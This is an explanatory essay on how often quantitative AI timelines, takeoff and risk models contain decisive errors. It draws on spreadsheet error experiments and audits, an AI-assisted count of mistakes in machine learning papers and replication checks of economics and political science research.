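# How often quantitative AI forecasts and risk models contain decisive errors

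## What a decisive error is and which AI models are at issue

Quantitative AI forecasts turn measured trends and expert guesses into a date, a speed or a probability. Many are small enough to fit in a spreadsheet or a short program. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI systems will be able to do most human work, how fast progress will be once AI does AI research, and how likely a catastrophe is. Nobody has audited a random sample of these models, so it is unknown how often they contain an error large enough to overturn their conclusions. The evidence is limited to error rates from neighbouring fields and a collection of individual cases.

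The question matters because a few of these models reach decision-makers. US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The same group now proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, until 2040. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. Within two days, two groups of authors published estimates, from a simulation, of how much time such measures gain.

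Outside checks of these models are scarce. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested two influential models, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors and Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff. They also concluded that independent researchers had not systematically searched the field's models for coding errors. These conclusions are the reviewers' judgement rather than a count, and there are exceptions, such as the timelines model behind AI 2027, which drew detailed outside criticism.

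### Three families of model

Compute extrapolation is the simplest design:

> training compute × algorithmic efficiency = effective compute → date when it passes a threshold

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build an AI system. Better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute, so the modeller multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency and projects the product forward. The threshold is harder to set, because Cotra based hers on estimates of how much computing the human brain does, and Sarma and colleagues point out that those estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

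Timelines and takeoff models add a feedback loop. "Timelines" refers to the date of a milestone, "takeoff" to the speed of progress after it:

> better AI → AI does more of the research → faster research → better AI → … → date of a milestone

A compact specimen is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its central equation gives the growth rate of software efficiency *S*:

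> *S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents set how quickly returns diminish. AI speeds up research through the term *L* / (1 − *f*). When AI does half the tasks, people move to the other half, and each remaining task gets twice the labour. In a second equation, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows. Better software therefore raises *f*, and a higher *f* speeds up software progress. METR's model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Project's simulation it derives from, the AI Futures Model, has 33.

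Risk and cost-benefit models multiply probabilities and values:

> chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 given step 1 × … × value at stake = expected loss → compare with the cost of acting

In an invented example, a disaster requires three steps with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, which gives it a 1% chance of happening. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion, and a $20 billion precaution that removes the risk looks worthwhile. But if any one of the three probabilities is more than five times too high, the true expected loss is below $20 billion and the precaution costs more than the loss it prevents.

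### Four kinds of error

A toy forecast, again with invented numbers, shows how such models go wrong. Suppose the best AI system today succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours. AI researchers call this task length a time horizon. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles every 6 months, and that AI can take over a certain job once the horizon reaches 256 hours. Going from 4 to 256 hours takes log₂(256/4) = 6 doublings, so AI would be able to take over the job in 36 months.

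A *mechanical error* is a mistake in carrying out the intended calculation, such as a wrong formula, cell range, unit or line of code. If the modeller types the natural logarithm instead of the base-2 logarithm, the formula returns 4.16 doublings and the forecast shrinks to 25 months. Professionals make such mistakes too. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used Imperial units where another expected metric ones (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008).

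A *specification error* is a wrong choice of model structure, even if the modeller does the calculations correctly. In the toy world, doublings come at an even pace, so a modeller who assumes that each one takes 10% less time than the last makes this error and gets an answer of 28 months. Real forecasters disagree about this choice. According to METR, the parameter in the AI Futures Model that controls whether successive doublings get easier could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

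An *input error* is a badly wrong value for a parameter or data point, given the evidence available when the modeller built the model. If the modeller copies a 9-month doubling time from an old chart when newer measurements of 6 months are available, the answer becomes 54 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Much of that cut came from new measurements, so the old estimate may have been reasonable when he chose it, and therefore not an input error.

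A *reporting error* is a mismatch between what a model does or finds and what its authors or users say about it. The 36 months in the toy forecast apply to an AI that succeeds half the time. Suppose a press summary reads "AI will do this job reliably within three years". If reliable means 80% success, and today's system manages that only on 1-hour tasks, then 256 hours is eight doublings, or 48 months, away. The formulas are correct, but the summary misstates the result. METR's note seems to contain a small real example. It gives the upper end of the gain in AI efficiency by 2035 as ten-million-fold in the opening and a hundred-million-fold later on. Its conclusion, that present trends lead to extremely powerful AI in the 2030s, holds with either figure.

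In practice, these kinds of error are hard to tell apart. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, observe that an auditor sees only the finished cell, not how it was produced. A natural logarithm typed by accident looks the same as one typed by someone who misunderstood doublings. In their own audits, they also found many cells where careful researchers could disagree about whether there was an error.

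### When an error is decisive

An error is decisive if correcting it would change the conclusion or decision that people used the model to support. Size alone does not determine whether an error is decisive. Powell and colleagues note that being off by 1% can be disastrous in one spreadsheet, while being off by 10% may not matter at all in another. They also found that the impact of errors was the least studied topic in their review.

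A hypothetical funder will pay for a safety project only if it would finish before AI can do the job in the toy forecast. One candidate project needs 30 months and another needs 42.

| Error | Months with the error | Months without it | 30-month project | 42-month project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical (wrong logarithm) | 25 | 36 | decision flips | no change |
| Specification (doublings speed up) | 28 | 36 | decision flips | no change |
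| Input (old doubling time) | 54 | 36 | no change | decision flips |
| Reporting (50% success read as reliable) | 36 | 48 | no change | decision flips |

Each of these errors is decisive for only one of the two projects. A shift from 36 months to 33 would change neither decision, but it would rule out a project that needs 34 months.

A simple mistake can shift a real forecast by a few months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model with three parameters: AI currently makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and full automation of coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A modeller who forgot to subtract the 1 would need only 3.3 doublings and would get January 2028, more than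 four months too early.

Those four months probably wouldn't matter to national planners. Sarma and colleagues consider even the difference between 2027 and 2030 to be of "limited operational consequence", since governments should prepare for a range of dates anyway. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives advice that depends more on exact timing. It puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and argues that most nontechnical people in AI safety should probably switch to advocacy or lobbying that could produce results within 6 to 12 months, a window in which four months is a large part.

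The Anthropic delay shows the same dependence in a real decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. If that estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the true figure is three or four weeks. That would still disappoint someone who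 hoped to gain a year, but it might well change the mind of someone comparing the delay with a rival's two-month lead.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to test another of Amodei's proposals, a pause between training a new system and using it for AI research. They concluded that the pause would not provide the "extra year or two" he had hoped for. The true delay would have to be almost three times their estimate of 126 days to reach even one year, so their conclusion could withstand a fairly large error. But Lifland relied on the same model, so a specification error in it would affect both sets of results.

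### Missed forecasts and faulty models

Whether a forecast comes true is weaker evidence about the model behind it than it looks. A sound model with an 80% range should miss that range one time in five. Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues forecast what happens if developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown could make their dates wrong without showing a fault in the model.

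A miss may also discredit only part of a forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his March 2025 forecast. He had named four drivers of progress that would continue through 2028, and by his scoring they have so far. But his capability forecasts for the end of 2026 were too slow. That error counts against his numbers more than against his account of what drives progress.

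An accurate result can also mislead, because errors can offset each other. If a model combines two of the toy errors, the natural logarithm and the 9-month doubling time, it multiplies 4.16 by 9 and returns 37 months. The correct answer is 36, so anyone who judged the model by its result would call it excellent despite both errors.

Agreement between methods has a similar weakness. Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three ways of anchoring their model gave similar dates for automated coding. But all three set the effective compute that automated coding requires and feed it into the same simulation, so an error elsewhere in the simulation would affect them all.

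There is hardly any past data for testing models of automated research. METR considers backtesting its model, or running it on earlier data, probably infeasible because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Errors therefore have to be found by inspecting the model itself.

### Verification and validation

Engineers who build simulations distinguish verification, which means checking that the modeller carried out the intended calculation correctly, from validation, which means checking that the calculation was right for the purpose. Recomputing the toy forecast by hand is verification, and it will reveal the wrong logarithm. It will not reveal that the forecast wrongly assumes doublings speed up. Finding that error requires validation, by comparing the assumption with data on past doublings. Finding input errors also requires validation, by tracing each number to its source. Both kinds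 of check can miss reporting errors unless someone compares the published claims with the model's output.

A model is validated for a particular purpose, so it can pass for one use and fail for another. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a theory or model is "adequate" rather than correct. Newtonian mechanics is false in detail but adequate for many calculations, though not for the orbits of electrons. Similarly, an AI model good enough to support a forecast of "probably within ten years" may be far too coarse to rank a 14-day waiting period against a six-week training delay.

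### What an error rate needs

Estimating how often AI models contain decisive errors requires a defined population of models, a method of detecting errors and a threshold for how important an error must be to count. The term "AI forecasts" does not define a population, because it leaves open whether each quarterly revision of a model counts again and whether a three-parameter blog post counts the same as a simulation with 33 parameters. Critics tend to pick models that are prominent or look wrong, so the share of criticised models that turn out to be faulty cannot be taken as the share for all models.

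The method of detection limits which errors a count can include. Rerunning code will catch a wrong logarithm but not the choice of a wrong curve, and any check misses some of the errors it could detect. The threshold for counting an error can also change the result greatly. Ord and colleagues cite an error rate of about 88% from audits of working spreadsheets, while Powell and colleagues report that people interviewed by the spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko put the share of spreadsheets with "serious" errors at 5%.

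## Experiments and audits of spreadsheets and financial models

The 88% and 5% figures both trace back to the work of Raymond Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii who has collected studies of spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. Researchers study these errors through experiments and field audits. In an experiment, they give participants a problem with a known answer and count the mistakes in each spreadsheet. In a field audit, they inspect spreadsheets that organisations already use, without knowing how many errors there are to find.

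### Error rates in the laboratory

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, pooled 14 experiments in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets for various tasks. On average, 3.9% of their cells were wrong. Programmers make mistakes at a similar rate, with inspectors finding errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in the four large collections of industry code inspections that Panko lists. He puts the usual error rate for simple but nontrivial mental work at 1% to 5%.

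Results vary widely between experiments. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), an earlier survey, lists cell error rates from 1% to 21%, though the 21% includes errors counted before participants had a chance to correct them. Of 1,170 spreadsheets, 51% contained at least one error, and most of those spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells.

Experience seems to help less than one would expect. Panko and Sprague gave the same task to undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. Their cell error rates were 2.2%, 2.1% and 1.1%, respectively. Panko reports no significant difference, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the test could easily have missed a real halving of the error rate. In his 2016 paper, he cites research on human error in which novices make up to twice as many mistakes as experienced workers, with little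 further improvement after about six months in a job.

Working in groups reduced errors more. In one experiment, 86% of people working alone produced a faulty spreadsheet, compared with 27% of groups of three. People also underestimated their chance of making an error. In another experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made one, but 86% had.

Many of these mistakes were errors of logic or omission rather than typing slips. In an experiment that Panko ran with Halverson, 45% of the errors were faulty logic, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical, Panko's term for mistyping and pointing to the wrong cell. An omission leaves out something that belongs in the model, so it is a very simple kind of specification error. When participants had to price a wall, 53% of the errors were omissions, mostly because people forgot the crew size, the number of days or the hours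 in a day. Panko blames the task's wording, which packed too many numbers into two sentences.

### How many errors a checker finds

In other experiments, participants look for errors in a finished spreadsheet. Panko counts nine such experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the errors on average. Anderson gave experienced developers a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Fewer than one in ten spotted the three hardest, more than 40% missed even the simplest, and nobody found all 14.

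In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If each person missed 37% of the errors independently of the others, a team of three would miss only 5% (0.37³) and find 95%. The shortfall suggests that an error one person misses is likely to be missed by the next person too. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, add that the groups in this experiment tended just to pool the errors their members had already found.

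The checker's expertise also matters. In an experiment by Galletta and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people with accounting expertise found more errors than others, while people with spreadsheet expertise found errors faster but did not find more. Auditing software is a weak substitute for either kind of expertise, since the programs Anderson tried caught 27% of the planted errors.

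### From cells to whole models

A low error rate per cell can still mean a high error rate per model. Suppose each of *n* cells in a chain of calculations has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

> chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Cell error rate | 20 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 55% | 98% |
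| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Panko argues from this calculation that a large spreadsheet is very likely to have at least one wrong bottom-line value. Here *n* should count separately written formulas, because copying one formula down a thousand rows creates closer to one opportunity for error than a thousand.

Errors cluster in some workbooks, which the independence assumption ignores. In the literature review that supplied the 5% figure, Powell and colleagues cite an audit of three workbooks from a single firm with cell error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. In an extreme case, if half of all modellers never made a mistake and the other half got 7.8% of cells wrong, the average would still be 3.9%, but about 50% of 100-cell models would contain an error, rather than the 98% the formula gives. The formula overstates the share of faulty models whenever error rates vary between modellers.

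The experiments fit this pattern. At an error rate of 3.9% per cell, the formula predicts that 63% of 25-cell spreadsheets and 86% of 50-cell ones contain an error. Panko reported an average of 51% in 2000. The comparison is rough because he drew the 3.9% and the 51% from different sets of experiments.

The formula also does not account for modellers who notice an absurd result and trace it to its cause. It does not measure the size of an error, which determines whether the error matters.

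### Where the 91%, 94% and 88% come from

Panko relied on four audits of working spreadsheets, all from 1997 or later. Two came from the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG, one from Lukasik, who rebuilt two spreadsheets in a financial modelling language, and one from Butler, of the British tax authority.

| Auditor | Spreadsheets | Faulty | What counted as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 21 | off by at least 5% |
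| KPMG | 22 | 20 | "major errors" |
| Lukasik | 2 | 2 | not stated |
| Butler | 7 | 6 | extra tax due |
| Total | 54 | 49 (91%) | |

Older audits found much lower error rates. In 1992 Butler reported errors that required additional tax in only 11% of 273 small-business returns, and including the older studies lowers Panko's overall rate to 24%. Panko attributes the higher rates in later audits to better methods. But Powell and colleagues describe a later procedure in which the tax authority dropped low-risk spreadsheets early and inspected only a small subset in detail. If the seven spreadsheets in Butler's later sample had gone through such a filter, they would have been worse than average even before detailed inspection.

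The 11% figure is cited less often than the 91% figure but may be more useful here. It comes from by far the largest sample, and the tax authority counted an error only if correcting it changed the tax bill, which is nearly the definition of a decisive error. The figure is still probably too low, because Butler left out mistakes that cost the taxpayer money and the older methods missed many errors.

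The increase from 91% to 94% in the share of faulty spreadsheets came mainly from financial models. Lawrence and Lee reported on the consulting firm Mercer's audits of 30 models for financing large projects. The models averaged 2,182 unique formulas each, and all 30 had faults. The auditors queried 6.9% of the formulas on average and 22.5% in the worst model. Adding these 30 models and one audit from 1995 brings Panko's table to 85 spreadsheets, of which 80 (94%) were faulty. A version of the table with three more faulty workbooks also gives 94%, with an average cell error rate of 5.2%.

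Powell and colleagues criticized both averages. Three of the seven sources behind them were unpublished, and most gave little or no information about how errors were defined or looked for. Lawrence and Lee's models make up 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the 5.2%, yet their 6.9% refers to "issues" that auditors raised on a first version. Developers then revised each model an average of six times before it was complete. Powell and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not support a reliable number, but they did not conclude that the true rate was negligible.

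A further problem, which they do not raise, is possible bias from the firms that counted the errors. Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG and Mercer supplied 75 of the 88 spreadsheets in the larger version of the table. Firms that sell model audits have a commercial interest in high error rates, and the models that clients pay them to check may be unusually risky or unfinished.

A MarketWatch article by Olshan (2013) brought the 88% figure to the public in April 2013, after the discovery of a spreadsheet error in the work of the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. Nine days later, Abrigo's *Are you sure your spreadsheets are error-free* (2013) repeated the figure and traced it to a 2008 analysis of multiple studies. The arithmetic suggests that Panko combined two samples. Errors were found in 83 of the 88 spreadsheets behind the 94% figure and in 16 of 25 in a later audit by Powell's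 team, which makes 99 of 113, or 88%. If so, the 88% figure comes mostly from the same data as the 94% figure, lowered by the addition of a better-documented sample in which 64% of spreadsheets had errors.

### How much difference the errors made

That later audit, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007), is the best evidence on the size of errors. Powell, Lawson and Baker had previously inspected 50 spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition. They had no access to the people who built those spreadsheets, so when they could not be sure a suspicious formula was wrong, they sometimes let it pass. For the new study they recruited two consulting companies, a large financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Five volunteers at each organization supplied one spreadsheet apiece.

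Two researchers independently audited each spreadsheet. They ran software that maps formulas and flags odd ones, then read every unique formula and most of the copied ones. They pooled their findings, reviewed them with the developer, and classified each issue as an error, poor practice or no error. They then corrected the errors one kind at a time and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed.

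The trained auditors, working in pairs, raised 381 issues, but only 117 proved to be errors after they talked to the spreadsheets' authors. The other two-thirds or so were mistaken or trivial objections. If the same share of the 6.9% of formulas that Lawrence and Lee's auditors queried had real errors, the error rate would be about 2% of all formulas, close to what other audits found.

Correcting the 117 errors had these effects:

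| Change in the affected figure | Errors |
|---|---|
| None | 47 |
| Less than 10% | 47 |
| 10% to 100% | 15 |
| More than 100% | 4 |
| Undefined, because the figure had been zero | 4 |

The 47 errors without effect often arose when a formula pointed to the wrong cell and that cell happened to hold the same number as the right one. Such an error is harmless only until somebody changes one of the two numbers. Another 24 errors changed a figure by less than $10,000. The largest dollar change was $110,543,305, or 137.5%, in a workbook from one of the two big companies.

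For a comparison with AI models, counting workbooks is more useful than counting errors. Of the 25 workbooks, nine had no errors, five had errors that changed no figures, and 11 (44%) had an error that changed at least one figure. The largest change was more than 10% in eight workbooks (32%) and more than 100% in four (16%). These percentages are imprecise because the sample is small. Even if the workbooks had been chosen at random, eight in 25 would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 54%. They were volunteered, so they also may not be representative.

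The 32% is not a rate of decisive errors either. Powell and colleagues had expected each spreadsheet to lead to a few key outputs, but many had hundreds or thousands of results that fed into nothing else. Errors often changed a figure that no decision depended on. The developers thought few of the spreadsheets contained errors that would destroy their usefulness. Some said they had known a formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen that it gave the right answer. Developers have a motive to think their errors are harmless, and the researchers left open whether they were correct.

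Powell and colleagues conjecture that so many errors are harmless because developers watch the outputs they care about, fix what goes wrong there and leave mistakes in parts that nobody reads. If this is right, the small errors in the table are what remained after the developers removed larger ones. Formal testing cannot explain this pattern, because most developers did none. They mostly blamed time pressure for the poor quality of their spreadsheets.

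Some high-stakes workbooks were built less carefully than low-stakes ones. One of the best workbooks scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where the worst result of a mistake would have been somebody working two shifts in a row. The financial firm used its workbooks to calculate tax liabilities in the billions, but they were hard to understand and error-prone.

Errors were concentrated in a few workbooks here too. Two workbooks from the same organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors, while the five from a small consulting company had none. In total, nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors, whereas fewer than one in 100 would have none if errors were spread at random at the average of 4.7 per workbook. Differences in size explain some of this, since the workbooks ranged from 2 to 135 sheets.

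*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (Croll, 2008) proposes a test based on a consulting company's five spreadsheets, none of which had an error that affected a result. An auditor draws five of an organisation's spreadsheets at random, and if none has such an error, the organisation probably has a working system for controlling errors. At the error rate in the rest of the sample, five spreadsheets without such errors would occur by chance 1.8% of the time. The test is reasonable for a random draw, but the consulting company's staff chose which workbooks to submit, and Croll singled the company out after seeing its results. His significance tests therefore make its record look more remarkable than it was.

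Croll's paper itself also contains a mechanical error, giving 16 out of 20 as 75% instead of 80%. The error is not decisive. Correcting it lowers the probability that an organisation would produce five entirely error-free spreadsheets by luck from 0.1% to 0.03%, which slightly strengthens his argument.

Other audits give only scattered information on the size of errors. Powell and colleagues list one large spreadsheet whose results were off by 1.2%, another that was off by 16%, and three workbooks in which the auditor saw no result wrong enough to hurt the company. Coopers & Lybrand's finding that 21 of 23 spreadsheets were off by at least 5% is far worse than these results. An unusual sample or a looser definition than the one in Panko's table could explain the difference, but nobody can tell which without a published method.

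### How many errors the auditors missed

Panko thinks that Powell and colleagues missed many errors. Their auditors, who were students and recent graduates with about ten hours of training in the method, spent an average of 3.25 hours on each of 50 spreadsheets and found errors in 0.9% of cells, excluding numbers typed directly into formulas. More intensive inspections, which took about a week of one person's time, found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) adds that the inspectors had only the spreadsheets to work from and may have missed human errors that software cannot flag. Powell and colleagues had already written that three hours seemed a reasonable time to spend on a spreadsheet that matters to an organisation, and they never suggested that their method could find every error.

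The gap between the two sides is narrower than the tone of their dispute suggests. The cell error rates from intensive checking are at most three times as high as Powell's, and they come from three spreadsheets. Both sides agree that errors are common. Panko wants far more testing because there are so many errors, and he thinks it should take 20% to 40% of development effort. Powell and colleagues are less worried because of the effects they found those errors to have. If missed errors resemble the ones that auditors found, many of them are harmless too. But omissions and misunderstandings of the problem are the hardest errors to detect, and they could easily do more damage than a wrong cell reference.

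Auditors can estimate how many errors they missed by having two people inspect a model separately. If each finds 10 errors and 5 are on both lists, the second person has found half of the first person's errors. This suggests that each finds about half of all errors, so the total is about 20. Together they have found 15, so about 5 remain. The estimate is too low if the same errors are hard for both people to find. Panko regrets that nobody had collected such data on working spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues had two auditors independently inspect each of their 25 spreadsheets, but they reported only the pooled findings.

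### Whether faulty spreadsheets lead to bad decisions

Modelling errors can ruin decisions, as they did in well-known disasters such as JPMorgan's faulty risk model and the abandoned award of Britain's West Coast rail franchise. Such cases do not establish how often this happens, because nobody counts the faulty models that did no harm.

For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, senior managers and analysts in business, government and non-profit organisations. All but one had come across spreadsheet errors. Of the 44 whose answers could be classified, 25 considered such errors a significant threat to decisions, 10 used spreadsheets for decisions but were not particularly worried, and 9 did not use them directly for decisions.

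Most respondents could name cases where an error had led to a loss or a bad decision. A large non-profit had relied for several years on a faulty worksheet for calculating returns, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. An analyst found a multimillion-dollar mistake by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board. But no respondent suggested that bad decisions were nearly as common as faulty spreadsheets.

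The interviewees gave two main reasons. Almost all of them (96%) checked whether the results seemed plausible to them, and a sizeable minority trusted this "sniff test" to catch any error big enough to matter. They also treated a spreadsheet as one source among several, and a financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision".

Panko considers the sniff test, or checking whether a result looks reasonable, popular but largely useless. In the audit of 25 workbooks, most of the surviving errors were small, as expected if people notice large ones, but four errors that changed a figure by more than 100% had also survived.

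The interviews probably understate the harm, because executives can report only the errors that somebody discovered. Caulkins and colleagues also found their interviewees through personal and institutional contacts. The interviews are more useful for learning where errors come from. Inaccurate data was the most common complaint, mentioned by 76%, while 33% mentioned errors in the model itself. Some of the bad data came from wishful thinking, when analysts adjusted uncertain inputs until the base case gave the answer they preferred.

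Few organisations had checks that would catch this. In 73% of organisations, someone other than the developer reviewed spreadsheets, but only 13% used test cases and 7% used auditing software. At least eight interviewees described important spreadsheets receiving less review than ordinary ones because they were confidential, time was short or a senior executive had built them alone.

### What carries over to AI models

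Many AI forecasts run on short scripts rather than 15-sheet workbooks. Of the spreadsheet findings, the basic rate of human error should apply best to these scripts, since people make mistakes in lines of code about as often as in cells. By the compounding formula, a 200-line script with errors in 2% of its lines has a 98% chance of containing at least one. According to Panko's 2000 survey, several stages of professional testing leave errors in 0.1% to 0.3% of lines. At 0.2%, the chance falls to 33%. It is unknown where a typical forecasting script falls between those two cases. These studies also predate AI coding assistants, so they did not measure error rates in AI-written scripts.

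Short scripts are easier to check. According to Panko, software inspectors work best at about 100 lines an hour and tire after about an hour. A small team could therefore read a 200-line model properly in two sittings. Powell and colleagues had hoped to expose errors by changing a spreadsheet's inputs and watching its outputs, but they often could not tell which cells were inputs and which were outputs. A forecasting model with eight named parameters and one headline date does not have that problem. But the smallest of Lawrence and Lee's 30 models had the highest share of questionable formulas.

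The finding that 40% of errors changed nothing probably does not apply to AI forecasts. An error in a workbook with thousands of separate results will often leave the important ones unchanged, whereas most lines of a forecasting script affect the same date or probability. How much an error changes the answer depends on the form of the calculation. In the toy forecast from the previous section, setting the target horizon twice as high as intended adds one doubling, which lengthens the forecast from 36 months to 42, or by 17%. A doubling time that is 50% too long makes the whole forecast 50% too long. When a model multiplies a chain of probabilities, an error of 50% in any one of them changes the final risk by 50%. Feedback can amplify errors further. In METR's model, entering 95% instead of 90% for the share of research tasks that AI can do doubles the human labour available for each remaining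 task.

Checking whether a result looks plausible is also much less effective for AI forecasts. A finance director knows roughly what last year's budget was, but nobody has a comparable figure for the year in which AI will automate its own research. If an error moved the answer from 2035 to 2029, the result would still look plausible. Grossman (2008) observes that people judge a model's accuracy subjectively when its true output is unknowable, and warns of expectation bias. A forecaster who looks for bugs only when a date seems wrong will tend to remove errors that contradict their prior beliefs and keep those that agree with them.

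Grossman distinguishes errors in the inputs, the model and its implementation on the computer, and notes that researchers have concentrated on implementation. Powell and colleagues could not check most of the input data, because nobody had documented where it came from. They knew beforehand that auditing a spreadsheet would not reveal whether its author had formulated the problem correctly, and they thought errors of formulation might be the most consequential. An AI forecasting script could pass every audit described here and still be badly wrong, because the inputs are often guesses and the choice of curve can shift the predicted date by decades.

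## Reproductions and error checks of published research

Published research resembles AI forecasting more than company workbooks do, because it is analytical and public, and reviewers have often read it before publication. Researchers check it by reading papers for mistakes or by rerunning the original code on the original data.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built from OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to count mistakes in 2,500 AI papers, randomly sampled from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. The checker first lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, an invalid step in a proof or a number that differs between text and table. A second pass removes false alarms and marks potentially substantive mistakes. The checker does not assess novelty, writing quality or the design of experiments,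 so it misses many specification errors.

It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Of the flagged mistakes, 54% were in mathematics or formulas. The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake was 27% across the whole sample (24% at ICLR, 31% at NeurIPS and 36% at TMLR).

The checker flagged at least one suspected mistake in 99.2% of the papers. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (Cheng Qian 程浅, 2026) repeated that figure in a Chinese headline about AI auditing a hundred years of papers, although the sample began in 2018. Bianchi and colleagues reviewed all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. If flags and false alarms are spread at random, removing the false alarms lowers the average to about 3.9 mistakes per paper and the share of papers with at least one to about 98%. The share falls only slightly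 because it counts papers with any mistake, including a reference to Figure 7 that should have been to Figure 2.

The 83% figure is less certain. All 60 papers had at least one flag for a potentially substantive mistake, compared with only 27% of the full sample, and the checker may be more or less accurate on papers without such a flag. The people who built the checker also judged its flags.

Missed mistakes, by contrast, raise the estimate. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. At that rate, 3.9 confirmed mistakes per paper would imply about 6.5 real ones. This figure is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

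### What counts as substantive

A mistake counted as substantive if it could change some of a paper's results, alter how readers interpret them, or cause "non-obvious confusion for a typical reader". This standard is much weaker than the one for a decisive error. One paper said a dataset had 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The human judge called this substantive because it could mislead readers, but nothing in the example suggests that the paper's results depended on it. Another paper, on optimal control, counts the same towards the 27%, although an error in a proof invalidated three of its four main theoretical results.

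Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as substantive and the human judges rated 86, with 62 in common. The judges upgraded 24 (13%) of the 187 mistakes that the checker had called minor. If they would have upgraded mistakes at a similar rate in papers without a substantive flag, many of those papers also contain a substantive mistake, and the 27% figure is too low. False alarms among the substantive flags would make it too high. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about these counts. They think most of the mistakes leave the papers' main conclusions intact, but they did not count the papers whose conclusions fail.

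Their checker also had access only to the papers, not to the code or raw data, where a modeller's mechanical errors are most likely to be.

### Rerunning economics and political science

The Institute for Replication organises checks of the code and data behind many papers, often at one-day events where small teams choose a paper from a shortlist. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 110 papers checked, 79 from economics and 31 from political science. All appeared in 2022 or 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. The teams worked on each paper for an average of 13 days, compared with the few hours that Powell's auditors spent on a spreadsheet.

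Researchers reproduced the published results 85% of the time and found coding errors in about 25% of the papers, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. Both figures can be true because rerunning code that contains a bug produces the same wrong number. The worst errors included large-scale duplication of observations, mislabeling of the main treatment variable, and use of a different statistical model from the one the article described.

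The 25% is probably an underestimate, because teams will have missed some errors and only about 30% of the papers came with both raw data and the code that cleaned it. False alarms are less of a concern than with an AI checker, because the institute sent each report to the original authors. According to Brodeur and colleagues, no dispute remained at the end about whether a coding error existed, though some authors disputed its importance.

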